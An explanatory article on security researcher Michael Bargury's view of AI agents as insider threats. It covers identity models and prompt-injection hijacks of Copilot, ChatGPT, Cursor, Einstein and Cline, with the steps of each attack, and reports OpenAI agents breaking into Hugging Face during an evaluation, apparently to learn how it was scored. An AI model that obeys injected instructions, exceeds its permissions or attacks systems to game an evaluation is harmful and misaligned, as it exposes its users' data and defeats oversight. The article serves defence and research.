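# Michael Bargury on AI agents as insider threats and non-human identities

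## Who Bargury is, and how software comes to act under an employee's identity

Michael Bargury is a security researcher and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. He argues that an agent inside a company has access that an outsider can take over, so the company should worry about it roughly as it would about an employee who might turn against it. Earlier, in 2022, he pointed out that software office workers build for themselves often runs under its maker's own account, which leaves security staff with no good way to tell the program's actions from the person's.

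Bargury was previously a senior architect in the CTO office of Microsoft's cloud security division, where he started security product work on connected devices, programming interfaces and the Dynamics business software, according to the author's note in his *Credential Sharing as a Service* (2022). He and Ben Kliger founded Zenity around 2021, according to Gilad (2026) in the Israeli business daily *Globes*, and the technology company F5 agreed to buy it in December 2026. Bargury also led a project at OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, to draw up a top ten for applications built with little or no code. "Account impersonation" is first on that list. Zenity's research group has also contributed to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated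 into MITRE ATLAS* reports eight techniques and four subtechniques, while Zenity counts 14 techniques and subtechniques specifically about agents.

### The terms, in one office

A company might give its office manager an assistant that reads the manager's email and calendar, books rooms and answers routine messages. The assistant is an *AI agent*, meaning software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, in this case the email, calendar and booking systems. The manager's account is an *identity*, an account under which the company's systems recognise a person or a program. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves the identity to a system. A *permission* is a right attached to the account, such as reading the shared calendar or deleting a booking.

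If the assistant works under the manager's account on the manager's behalf, it has *delegated access*. The company could instead open a separate account for the assistant, which Bargury called an *application identity* in 2022. The security industry uses the broader term *non-human identity* for all accounts and credentials used by software rather than people. Dina (2026), in *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*, applied the term to whatever agents use to reach company data, and Microsoft uses "nonhuman identities" in much the same sense.

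An *insider threat* is harm done through legitimate access to an organisation. An office manager, for example, might sell the salary file or email it to the wrong address. A thief who logs in with the manager's password also counts, because the thief is using the manager's legitimate access.

*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) quotes an office example from F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invite, and the agent that processes the invite exposes files and passwords across the systems it can reach. An agent that an outsider directs this way is a *hijacked agent*. The attack is *zero-click* because nobody in the office has to click on anything. The attacker needs no stolen password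 to start because the agent already has access, and the damage depends heavily on whose access it is.

### How an application ends up with its maker's account

Bargury worked out that question for an older kind of software, the low-code and no-code platforms that let employees who are not programmers assemble small applications by dragging components around a screen. His explanation of their security problem, in the first of two columns for the trade publication Dark Reading, begins with how long it takes to get permissions. A new employee may wait more than a month for the permissions the job requires. Getting access for a new application can also be slow, since the maker's manager, that manager's manager and the team that owns the data may all have to approve it. A few months later, an automatic clean-up may withdraw the access unless the maker asks to keep it. The platform vendors were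 trying to remove every obstacle between an employee and a working application, including permissions. So they let makers embed their existing login in the application and, as Bargury put it, "circumvent the enterprise permissions model entirely."

Software can come to act under an employee's identity through OAuth, the standard behind the pop-up window in which a person agrees to let one application into another. The pop-up looks familiar every time, but the person may be agreeing to one of two things. The first is to give the application access in its own right. The service then issues it a separate identity, which security staff can monitor, restrict to particular network addresses and cut off without affecting anyone's account. The second is to let the application act on the person's behalf. It then queries the service *as that person*, and if the person uses five such applications, all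 five share that one identity. An administrator reading the logs cannot easily distinguish any of them from the person.

On-behalf access was designed for times when somebody was using the application, but many services offered applications no other kind of access. To let an application fetch data when nobody was logged in, engineers had it log in as a user once, save the token that the service returned, and keep presenting that token after the user had left. On a low-code platform, the user is typically the maker. This workaround would have failed if tokens expired quickly, but Bargury wrote in 2022 that most services issued tokens valid for 12 months. He named no services and cited no survey for that figure, which describes practice at the time.

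Once a platform has recorded a login, it can let other people use it through *connections*, which are wrappers around a user's token or a stored password. A connection lets an application read personnel records, say, or permanently delete a Slack channel, and its creator can share it with a colleague, a team or the whole organisation. Bargury compared sharing a connection to sharing a password, and complained that many platforms required only a single checkbox to do it. Sharing an application sometimes also shared the underlying connection without notifying anyone. In his example, an employee who shares an expenses application so that colleagues can submit their reports could also give them access to the database containing everyone's reports.

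Bargury called the arrangement "credential sharing as a service". In an interview for Dark Reading's *Are Low-Code Apps a Ticking Access Control Time Bomb?*, ahead of a conference talk in 2023, he said the vendors marketed it as a feature because it made people productive. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, a company that sells access management, said credential sharing would make it harder for a company to report accurately on who has access to what. Chris Hughes of the security firm Aquia called such platforms incompatible with secure coding environments. Bargury did not want companies to block them, since employees would "just use something else". He preferred a few approved platforms with automatic safeguards.

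Bargury called credential sharing "the norm, not the exception", and wrote that dedicated accounts for such applications existed but were little used. Neither column gives a proportion, though he did have data to draw on. The announcement of a webcast he gave, RSA Conference's *OWASP Top 10 Security Risks for Low-code/No-code* (2023), mentions a scan of more than 100,000 applications in hundreds of companies. Zenity sold governance software for these applications, so "the norm" is best read as the judgement of someone who was informed but had a commercial interest.

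### Jane's application

The second column, Bargury's *Watch Out for User Impersonation in Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (2022), follows one application through a multinational consumer company. He presents the story as a real case with some details changed and does not name the company.

Jane worked in customer care. She noticed that colleagues who joined a customer's case usually lacked the customer's support history and recent purchases, so customers had to keep repeating themselves. She built an application to show that information. Her colleagues had no permission to query the customer database, so Jane logged in to it herself and embedded her authenticated session in the application. She also added a rule that let users see only the cases assigned to them. Within a month hundreds of people were using the application, and customer satisfaction was rising.

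Then the company's security operations centre received a high-severity alert. Somebody inside the company seemed to be copying the entire customer database. The queries came from many network addresses and, oddly, kept returning to the same customers on different dates. Amy, the analyst on the case, wondered whether an attacker was trying to confuse the monitoring. All the queries were running under Jane's identity. Jane did not know why at first, and wondered whether somebody had stolen her password. She and Amy saw a possible connection only when Jane mentioned the application, and they needed the application security team to confirm it, because the database had recorded the queries as Jane's and had no record of the application.

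The company shut the application down, customer satisfaction fell, and the head of customer care asked for a permanent fix. As most people would, Jane removed her login from the application and changed it to query the database under each user's own identity, with permissions limited to that user's cases.

Two weeks later the same alert came back, again with many addresses and again with Jane's identity.

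The repair had changed which login the application used but had not cancelled the old one. When Jane first shared the application, the platform had also shared her database connection as a separate object that users could open directly. Several users had found it and assumed they were meant to use it. They preferred it to the application because it bypassed Jane's rule about assigned cases, which only the application enforced, and let them read every customer's records. The exposure ended when the company deleted the connection. The analyst then asked those users to discard any customer data they had kept.

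No attacker was involved, though the monitoring was right to raise an alarm. The evidence pointed to a malicious or compromised employee, but the cause was a popular application, and it took people who remembered building it to correct the mistake. Bargury is the only source for the incident, but vendors now describe much the same mechanism in their own manuals.

Bargury next asked whether people outside the company could reach those connections too. In *All You Need Is Guest*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, he showed that guest accounts, which companies give to suppliers and partners, could access credentials that employees had shared on Microsoft's low-code platform. He noted in his slides that he was working with Microsoft on fixes. In his later "insider" talks, he turned to agents.

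### Three identities an agent can run under

Like Jane's application, an agent that looks up customer cases needs an account to query the database. Jane wrote a fixed application with one rule about who could see what, but an agent's language model generates its queries as it runs, so the agent can reach something closer to everything its account and tools allow.

The documentation that vendors publish in 2026 describes three arrangements, and all of them are in use.

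| The agent runs as | What the connected system's logs show | Whose permissions apply | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| its maker | the maker, whoever was using the agent | the maker's, for every user | the maker's stored connection, or the maker's own access |
| its current user | that user, and on some systems the agent as well | that user's | the user's consent or token, or the user's own access |
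| itself | the agent's account | those an administrator gives the agent, the same for every user | the agent's account or any one of its credentials, with no effect on employees |

**The maker's identity.** Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code, keeps Jane's original design almost unchanged. A maker who adds a tool to an agent can let the tool sign in with the maker's own credentials. This option is on by default, although Microsoft warns that the agent's users might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Microsoft's separate advice on authentication reserves the maker's login for low-risk uses, such as a weather forecast or a support team's phone number. But people want to use it more widely. In January 2026, for example, a maker on Microsoft's support forum was looking for a way to let colleagues see data from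 ServiceNow, a system for handling internal requests, through the maker's own read-only access. The setting that finally worked was "maker-provided credentials".

Administrators can now forbid agents from using the maker's login. Microsoft scheduled the general release of that control for 25 August 2026, according to a notice reposted by itelio, an IT services company. But without the maker's login, every tool call needs a live person to sign in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. Engineers started recording tokens because of this same problem.

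OpenAI's business customers face a similar choice when they build agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues. An agent can run on each user's account or on a shared connection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* advises builders to set up the shared connection with a service account, an account that belongs to no person. It also warns that if builders publish an agent with their personal connections, anyone who can use it may be able to act "as the creator". An agent that works in Slack must use a shared connection because Slack cannot pause a run while each user logs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

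Some logs have improved since Jane's day. OpenAI's compliance records cover each agent run and each call to a connected application, so an investigator in Amy's position could now find the agent there. But a customer database that receives only the builder's credential will probably still list the builder. An investigator reading the database's log would have to know that an agent exists before thinking to check OpenAI's records.

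**The current user's identity.** Jane adopted this design in her repair, and several vendors make it their standard. Salesforce describes its employee agents as logged in as the person they are helping. Agents from the workplace software company Glean run by default with the permissions and tokens of whoever starts them, according to Glean's *Agent identity*. With this design, an employee who has no right to read the customer database does not gain that right by asking an agent. In Copilot Studio, users can also withdraw their own connections once they have finished with an agent.

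The problem of telling person and program apart remains. Glean concedes that under this default its agents' actions are "indistinguishable from that of the user", and that an agent may inherit all of an executive's access for a task that needs little of it. On this point the technology has advanced since Bargury described it in 2022. In Microsoft's Entra, which manages accounts and logins for many companies, a token can identify both the user, as its "subject", and the agent, as its "actor". A company whose systems record both fields can see that the manager's assistant opened a file, rather than the manager. The recorded login has also become a documented procedure. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* provides for refresh tokens, which obtain new access without a fresh login, so that an agent acting for a user can continue in the background.

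Microsoft offers a stricter variant in one of its development toolkits, where an agent can use only the permissions that it and its user both hold. In Microsoft's example, an agent with permission to read items cannot read them because its user lacks that permission. This addresses both users and agents that have too many permissions, though someone still has to decide which permissions the agent should have.

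In his 2022 column, Bargury treats giving software its own identity as the better arrangement, and the case for it is stronger for agents than it was for Jane's application. Glean lets an administrator create an account for the agent in each connected system and limit it to what the task needs, a rule called *least privilege*. The agent's actions then appear under its own name, and Glean records separately which person or schedule triggered it. Scheduled work no longer stops when an employee's token expires. An administrator can cut the agent off from one system by revoking one credential, without affecting any employee's access.

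The drawback of giving an agent its own account is that everyone who uses the agent gets the same access. If the account can read every customer record, then in effect so can the most junior person allowed to use the agent, unless something else in the agent's design prevents it. Glean notes that service accounts often have high privileges and tells administrators to choose deliberately who can use the agent. A separate identity makes it clear who did something and makes the agent easy to stop, but whether its access is too broad depends on how carefully someone set the permissions.

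Identity products for agents are spreading quickly, but an agent can have its own identity without using it to reach data. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio has automatically created an Entra identity for each new agent since 18 March 2026. Older agents can't be converted automatically, so their makers must rebuild them, and Microsoft advises companies to leave heavily used ones alone until it offers a better option. Even among new agents, only those running in Teams, Microsoft's chat application, authenticate with the new identity from end to end, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. Elsewhere, agents still reach data through the platform's older connections, which can hold a maker's login. An administrator may therefore see an agent listed under its own name while it queries the customer database with Jane's login.

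## How a hijacked agent comes to resemble a malicious insider

Jane's application appeared to be stealing data because hundreds of colleagues were working through her login. In Bargury's later talks, an outsider uses somebody else's access through an AI agent. He put the idea most plainly in "Your Copilot Is My Insider", a talk at the 2025 RSA Conference, a large security event. According to the abstract in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Your Copilot Is My Insider* (2025), the talk would show how an attacker can "subvert a Copilot into a malicious insider without access" and control both what it does and what it tells its user. In the demonstration, the attacker doesn't compromise an account; the assistant sends its own user a phishing message, and the user makes a bad decision.

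### From an outside email to an ordinary log entry

To hijack the office manager's assistant, an outsider first has to get it to read some text. This is usually easy, because email, calendar invites, shared documents and support forms exist to take in material from other people, including strangers.

The assistant then reads the text, either because the manager asks what is on today's calendar or because the company has set it to run whenever a message arrives. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore instructions it finds in an email, but they cannot guarantee that it will.

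If the model follows the outsider's text, the assistant can use its existing access to expose the manager's files, as in the calendar-invite example. It might instead give the manager a false answer and take no other action.

The company's systems then record a valid account opening a file or sending an email within its permissions. An analyst would have little reason to look closer unless the volume or recipient was unusual. In a press statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to 'Silent Hijacking,' Security Researchers Warn*, Bargury said, "Attackers can compromise your agent instead of targeting you, with similar consequences."

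### The demonstrations, 2024 to 2026

Bargury and three Zenity colleagues, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, Gal Malka and Lana Salameh, first attacked Microsoft's Copilot for office work at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Much of the talk assumed an attacker who had already broken into an employee's account. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Zenity's abstract for the talk, describes the attacker using Copilot to find sensitive data, extract it without generating logs and write phishing messages to colleagues. Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, replied that the risks were similar to those of other techniques used after a break-in, according to Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference*.

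Misner's answer is reasonable if the attacker already controls the account and could search the mailbox by hand. It does not address the rest of the research, in which the team hijacked Copilot by planting instructions in emails, Teams messages and calendar invites. Bargury had reported the flaws privately, and Microsoft said it was working with him on them. Fortune (2024) noted that the problem was "in no way unique to Microsoft".

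At Black Hat in August 2025, Bargury and Sharbat presented a wider set of attacks that Zenity (2025) named AgentFlayer. The table combines the list in Bargury's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025) with the replies vendors gave for SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*.

| Target | Where the outside text entered | Access the agent held | Result | Vendor response |
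|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Google Drive | a shared file | the user's Drive | stolen access keys, and lasting control through ChatGPT's memory | fixed; $1,111 reward |
| Customer-service agent built in Copilot Studio | an email | customer records | stolen customer records | fixed; $8,000 reward |
| Cursor, a coding tool, connected to the Jira ticket system | a support request that became a ticket | the developer's computer | stolen credentials | Cursor called it a known issue and advised users to connect only to trusted content |
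| Salesforce Einstein | a web form that opens customer cases | a sales representative's session | changed contact addresses, which diverted customers' email to the attacker | Salesforce said it fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025 |
| Google Gemini | an email or calendar invite | the answers the user relies on | a phishing link, or the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's | Google said new layered defences fixed this type of issue |
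| Microsoft Copilot | an email or calendar invite | the answers the user relies on | a phishing link | Bargury listed the report as closed and said the 2024 attacks still worked |

Zenity had told reporters that vendors would fix only the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws, but Google and Salesforce disputed this. Salesforce said its fix came almost four weeks before the talk, though Bargury's list still quoted an earlier reply that engineers were working on it. Bargury defined "fixed" in that list as "injection we used no longer works", so a differently worded message might still succeed.

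Bargury also used "zero-click" loosely. A developer still had to ask Cursor about tickets, and a sales representative still had to ask Einstein about cases. Neither did anything unwise, and he seems to have meant that by the term, since he said a layperson had no way to avoid the ChatGPT attack. He classed the Gemini attack as "1click" because it depended on the user acting on bad advice. Only the Copilot Studio agent ran from start to finish with no employee present.

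Bargury's list uses the phrase "malicious insider" only for Gemini, where the attacker exploits the user's trust in the assistant. In the Drive and Copilot Studio attacks, the attacker mainly exploits the agent's access. The comparison with an insider therefore rests on two separate things, trust and access. An agent with very few permissions could still do harm by giving its user a wrong account number.

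Bargury returned to the RSA Conference on 23 March 2026 with "Your AI Agents Are My Minions". Snyder (2026), in *This Week in AI Security*, lists zero-click attacks on Cursor, Salesforce Einstein, ChatGPT and Copilot, all of which had been targets the previous summer. The reported results were also similar and included developer secrets from Cursor and files from Google Drive. By August, Zenity had also turned to web browsers that an agent operates for the user. It reported that a set of zero-click flaws it calls PleaseFix affected every major agent-operated browser its team tested (Zenity, 2026).

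### A copy of a customer-service agent

The Copilot Studio attack, mainly Sharbat's work, is the best documented of these. Microsoft had published a video about a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. The agent read incoming customer emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right member of staff. Sharbat (2025) recounts in *A Copilot Studio Story 2* how he and his colleagues built and attacked a replica of this agent.

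They had already sent the replica an email that got it to reveal the names of its data files and the tools it could use. A second email got it to send the attacker an entire file listing which employee handled which customer account. The file had about ten rows, though Sharbat estimated that the agent could send about 100 at a time. A third email used what they had learned about the tools to get the agent to query Salesforce, which held the replica's customer records. Within a few seconds, as with the file, the agent sent back dozens of records, as many as would fit in one message.

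Nobody was logged in when those emails arrived, so the agent must have reached Salesforce through a stored connection like the one Jane's application used. The attacker did not need to know whose connection it was.

Sharbat and Bargury both described the result as the theft of a company's "entire CRM", its customer database. The database was a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. The experiment shows that Copilot Studio would let an agent with this design hand over its records. McKinsey's real agent may have had protections that the copy lacked, so the same attack might not have worked on it. Still, Sharbat thought McKinsey had made the crucial mistake of letting any email start the agent.

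Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April and rated the flaw critical. Sharbat judged from his own tests that the fix was mostly a classifier, a filter that tries to recognise malicious instructions before they reach the agent. He warned that attackers could get round it by rewording the message or hiding it in a harmless topic. He gave no example of a message that got past the filter, but his warning follows from how such filters work.

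### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google told SecurityWeek in 2025 that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice. Bargury thought most companies were not looking for it. Early in 2026 he wrote about two cases in which someone other than a researcher seemed to be attacking AI systems, but neither was quite the attack he had demonstrated.

In January he announced the *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* (2026). The security firms Defused and GreyNoise had set up decoy systems, and somebody was probing them for ways into commercial language models. GreyNoise counted 80,469 sessions from two internet addresses in eleven days. Both addresses had been used before to exploit known software flaws, so Bargury ruled out well-meaning researchers and suspected that criminals after money were responsible. The prober was looking for badly configured servers that would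 give free use of a model, and sent only simple test questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". No agent was hijacked, and Bargury was making a forecast when he suggested that such a person might go on to exploit agents with company data.

The word "first" is also doubtful. In July 2025 Bargury had written on his own blog about an attack, confirmed by Amazon, on the company's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Somebody had used a stolen access token to insert a malicious prompt into the product.

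The second case, which Bargury investigated in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), did involve a hijacked agent. The makers of Cline, another coding assistant, used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on their public project page. In late January an unknown person filed a report with an instruction in its title. The agent followed the instruction and ran the attacker's code, which led to the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software. On 17 February the attacker published an altered version of Cline, which was available for about eight hours. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

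The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and no malware. Partly for that reason, Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. The attacker had copied the method from the public test files of Adnan Khan, a researcher who reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and got no answer. Cline removed the sorting agent within about half an hour of Khan's going public on 9 February, but the attacker could still publish eight days later. Removing the agent had closed the way in but left working access in place, as with Jane's old database connection.

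Cline is the strongest real example here of an outsider using an agent's position against its owner. But hijacking the agent was only the first step, and the attacker did the lasting damage with a stolen credential, as in an ordinary break-in.

Other attackers have targeted agents in different ways. In February 2026, VentureBeat (2026) reported, somebody on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000, with the executive's OpenClaw assistant as the main selling point. The seller already controlled the computer, so the assistant was part of what was for sale. Microsoft (2026) described intrusions in August against three kinds of server that connect models to company data and hold many credentials. Zenity, in its account of that month, reported a live campaign that hid credential-stealing code in "skills", the add-ons that people download to give agents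 new abilities. Criminals clearly want what agents can reach, but in none of these cases did an outsider quietly direct a company's assistant to steal its files. So far, researchers have mostly just shown that such an attack is possible.

### Insider, gullible employee or confused deputy

A hijacked agent has an insider's access, so its actions look as normal as an employee's. Employees also believe what it tells them. Someone who would question bank details in a stranger's email may well accept them from the company's own assistant.

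The word "malicious" fits less well. An employee who steals usually has a reason, such as a grievance or a debt, and companies watch for signs of one. An agent gives no such warning because a single message can hijack it. It may behave normally again in the next conversation, unless the attacker has planted something in its memory, as in the ChatGPT demonstration. Companies deter employees with the threat of dismissal and prosecution, which has no effect on software. The outsider who wrote the message could face prosecution, but only if someone identifies them.

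An agent also works faster than a person. Bargury told Wired in 2024 that a hacker might spend days on one convincing phishing email, while Copilot could produce hundreds in a few minutes. A company that expects to catch a dishonest employee over weeks of odd behaviour may not have time to notice a hijacked agent.

A hijacked agent is more like an honest employee who has been fooled, and by 2026 Bargury was describing agents in much that way. "AI is just gullible," he told the technology news site The Register in March, as quoted in The Daily Perspective's *Enterprise AI Agents Remain Dangerously Vulnerable to Simple Text-Based Attacks* (2026), an AI-written article. He wanted people to see prompt injection as "actually just persuasion" rather than a technical matter. In one demonstration, his team presented credential theft to Cursor as a treasure hunt, and Cursor's safeguards did not stop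 it.

This is why an attacker needs no programming skill and why blocking one wording achieves little. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls current models far more gullible than people. A drive-through worker told to hand over the cash might ask the boss, while a model "will just make the call".

But persuasion is only part of what went wrong at Cline, whose system pasted strangers' titles into the agent's instructions and let the agent install software. A less gullible model might have refused, but Cline would not have had to depend on a refusal if the agent had no way to install software. Calling agents gullible could also lead a company to try to make them warier, as it would with staff, whereas Bargury wants limits that hold even after an agent has been fooled.

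An older term for a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority is *confused deputy*. Norm Hardy coined it in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user with no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission to write there, not the user's.

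Sharbat's replica failed in the same way. Salesforce checked that the agent was allowed to read customer records but couldn't detect that a stranger had asked for them. "Confused deputy" describes thefts like this better than "malicious insider" because it assumes no motive and draws attention to the missing check on whose request the program is serving. An engineer could fix Hardy's compiler by adding that check, but adding it to an agent is harder because the model receives the stranger's and the employee's requests mixed together.

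The older idea is less useful for understanding the Gemini attack. Giving somebody a false account number takes no special authority. The harm comes from the employee's trust in the answer, so the comparison with a dishonest colleague helps explain this attack.

### Misuse by employees, and agents that exceed their task

An employee, like an outsider, can use an agent to steal data. In June 2026 DTEX, which sells insider-threat monitoring, published tests of how that might work. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* describes two of them, both using Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's computer and can take orders from the user's phone. In one, researchers had it summarise Salesforce data and paste the summary into a draft email. In the other, it bundled selected files and transferred them through the Cowork app. Simple requests were enough,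 and the researchers needed 10 to 30 minutes to prepare the data for removal. DTEX's Alex Desmond said that comparable stages of an attack had taken a couple of hours six months earlier.

DTEX exploited no software flaw. The agent did what its user asked, using the user's own access. The malicious insider here is therefore a person, so motive and deterrence matter again. Afterwards, this is hard to tell apart from a hijacking. CyberScoop notes that a company that keeps no record of the prompts its agents receive may not be able to determine whether an employee gave the order, an outsider planted it or the agent went wrong by itself.

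That last possibility occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

Bargury's framing does not cover this incident. No outsider had hijacked the agents or persuaded them to attack, and to Hugging Face they were intruders with no legitimate access to abuse. Others have still connected such behaviour to Zenity's work. Dina (2026), in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*, discussed the company's fundraising alongside the break-in and described the danger as an agent that "acts on its own". Keren Katz, who leads vulnerability research at Zenity, similarly told OWASP Israel's annual conference that agents quite often receive a legitimate request and then do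 something forbidden, such as rerouting network traffic without approval, and nobody sees it, Hatoni (2026) reported in the Israeli trade publication *People and Computers*. Defending against this requires monitoring what an agent does even when everything it has read is harmless.

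## What inventory, narrower permissions and identity governance can do

In *Prioritizing security while adopting AI agents*, a 2025 Security Magazine podcast interview, Bargury said that an outsider's email or Teams message "ends up being internal data", and that an agent hijacked this way becomes "an agent of chaos".

Because a company can hardly stop accepting email, Bargury's advice in other interviews that year concerned how to handle agents that outsiders will sometimes control. The notes to YAAP's *The Call Is Coming From Inside the Agent*, a podcast from July 2025, give the rule as "build like it will go rogue". In August, commenting on his weblog about the news report *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), he called "Assume Prompt Injection" "a great takeaway". On that assumption, a control should be judged by how much it helps after an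 agent has obeyed the wrong person.

### Finding the agents

Bargury told Smith (2025) in *AI Agent & Copilot Podcast* that companies need a security programme for agents like the ones they run for insider risk. He wanted it to start by identifying which agents touch sensitive data. That takes some work, because large companies were using "at least like six or seven" agent platforms.

In a post for Zenity, Bargury's colleague Kayla Underkoffler recommends scanning continuously for agents, including unapproved ones, and assigning each a named business owner. To be useful in an emergency, the inventory also has to list each agent's tools, data and credentials. With such a list, Amy could have found Jane's application without relying on Jane to remember it. Underkoffler adds that an inventory often turns up shared credentials and accounts with too many permissions, which a company can fix without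 buying new tools.

She reports that large financial companies have found more than 150,000 "resources tied to agents and automations". This is Zenity's own figure, and it includes automations, so it does not show how many agents a company has.

Listing an agent does not restrict it, but an agent missing from the list may escape the other controls too. Many companies let agents work within set limits and step in only when something looks risky. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that this fails for agents the company does not know about. Even so, a company gains a lot by starting with sensitive data, as Bargury suggested, because an unlisted agent that checks the weather matters much less than a listed one that can read the customer database. One former bank security chief overstated the problem on a panel reported in Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise starts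 with identity*, saying that a company securing only 80% of its agents should not "even bother".

### Cutting permissions to the task

Zenity, like most of the industry, recommends least privilege for agents, which requires somebody to decide what each task needs. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises starting with no permissions and using activity logs to see which ones the agent uses. It also advises administrators to set a limit on permissions that still applies if someone later loosens the agent's own policy. AWS warns against granting more access whenever an agent reports an error, because people tend not to remove it later.

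Suppose a support agent reads incoming mail, can query 50,000 customer records and can send email. An attacker emails it an instruction to collect records and send them out, and the model follows the instruction. Suppose also that one outgoing message can hold 100 records, about what Sharbat estimated for his replica.

| How the company sets up the agent | Records the agent can reach | Where it can send them | What the attacker can get |
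|---|---|---|---|
| It uses its maker's identity | 50,000 | any address | all 50,000, in 500 messages |
| It has its own account with the same permissions | 50,000 | any address | all 50,000, in 500 messages |
| It can read only the record for the open case | 1 | any address | 1 record per case |
| It can read only that record and reply only to the customer's address on file | 1 | 1 address | nothing new, unless the attacker can read that customer's mail |

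Limiting the agent to the open case works only if ordinary software decides which customer the case belongs to. If the model decides, the attacker can name another customer. Even with a reliable check, an attacker who convincingly forges a customer's email address could get that customer's record. Taking the whole database this way would require 50,000 forged emails, one for each customer.

Fixing the recipient means that software fills in the address and the model cannot change it. In weblog notes on *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a framework for building safer agents, Bargury praised this kind of restriction, which limits what an agent can put into an action instead of removing the action. A support agent needs email to be of much use, but it can do its job writing only to the customer. Bargury also saw that a company can't just keep hostile mail away from the agent, because spam and private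 messages arrive in the same inbox. He called telling them apart "the BIG problem".

The company needs to limit both who receives the agent's replies and which records the agent can read. If it fixed the recipient but let the agent read all 50,000 records, an attacker could register as a customer and have the agent send the whole database to the attacker's address on file. Replies should also be plain text. Otherwise the agent could include an image whose web address contains customer data, and the customer's mail program might send that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

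Narrower permissions cut the possible theft from 50,000 records to one or none, but they do not make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker still hijacks the agent in all four cases. Even under the tightest limits, the agent could send a real customer a false answer or a phishing link from the company's own address.

### Giving each agent its own identity

In the example, moving the agent from its maker's account to its own account does not reduce what an attacker can steal. It does make records clearer and access easier to revoke. Bargury saw the same benefits for low-code applications in 2022, but most of the arguments for giving agents their own accounts now come from identity vendors and cloud companies.

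Okta, which sells identity management, says it can issue tokens that work for a single call, record both the person and the agent behind each action, and show whether somebody has reviewed an agent's access in the last 90 days. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and a review of permissions every quarter. Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack channels that Anthropic released in June 2026, has its own accounts because it works for many people at once, as Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains. An administrator decides what it can access. According to the security company Tenable, someone invited to the channel gets no new permissions but can usually give Claude instructions and see its output.

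Expiry matters because people forget about credentials. The breach of Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, affected more than 700 organisations and involved access tokens that had stayed active for months after the work they were issued for had ended, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In *The Agent Access Model*, Matt Silverlock of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare proposes credentials that expire when the task ends. He would also tie each one to a secret key withheld from the model, so that a stolen token would be useless without the key.

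These measures do much less against an attacker who directs an agent while it works, because the agent uses a valid credential. Sharbat's replica sent out dozens of customer records within seconds, so even a credential that expired after 15 minutes would have given it plenty of time. An organization revoking credentials can also miss a stolen one, as Cline did.

A broader objection is that identity governance suits predictable programs. A payroll program takes the same steps every month, so an administrator can list what it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works. Schneider's *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap* gives the example of a customer-service agent with access to an order system. It may only look up orders today but might decide tomorrow that cancelling an order or issuing a refund would help. In Rasmussen's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial*,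 Rains, security chief at the alarm company ADT, asks how anyone can set privileges for such software: "Can you predict what they need?"

Some of the critics work for companies with other products to sell. The company aizome sponsored an SC Media segment that calls governance for non-human identities insufficient for agents, and the company's chief executive was the guest. Tomer Teller, a product executive at Zenity, called the attention to identity in Claude Tag "understandable, but incomplete" and said the larger change was the move to "controlling agent intent".

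An administrator can decide what an agent may do without predicting what it will do. If a support agent never needs to issue refunds, the company can withhold that permission, and the agent can't issue one whatever the model outputs. Silverlock proposes that the company define each kind of task once, in a template, and deny everything the template leaves out. Rains's own suggestions of temporary access, human approval for risky actions and quick revocation also fit within identity governance.

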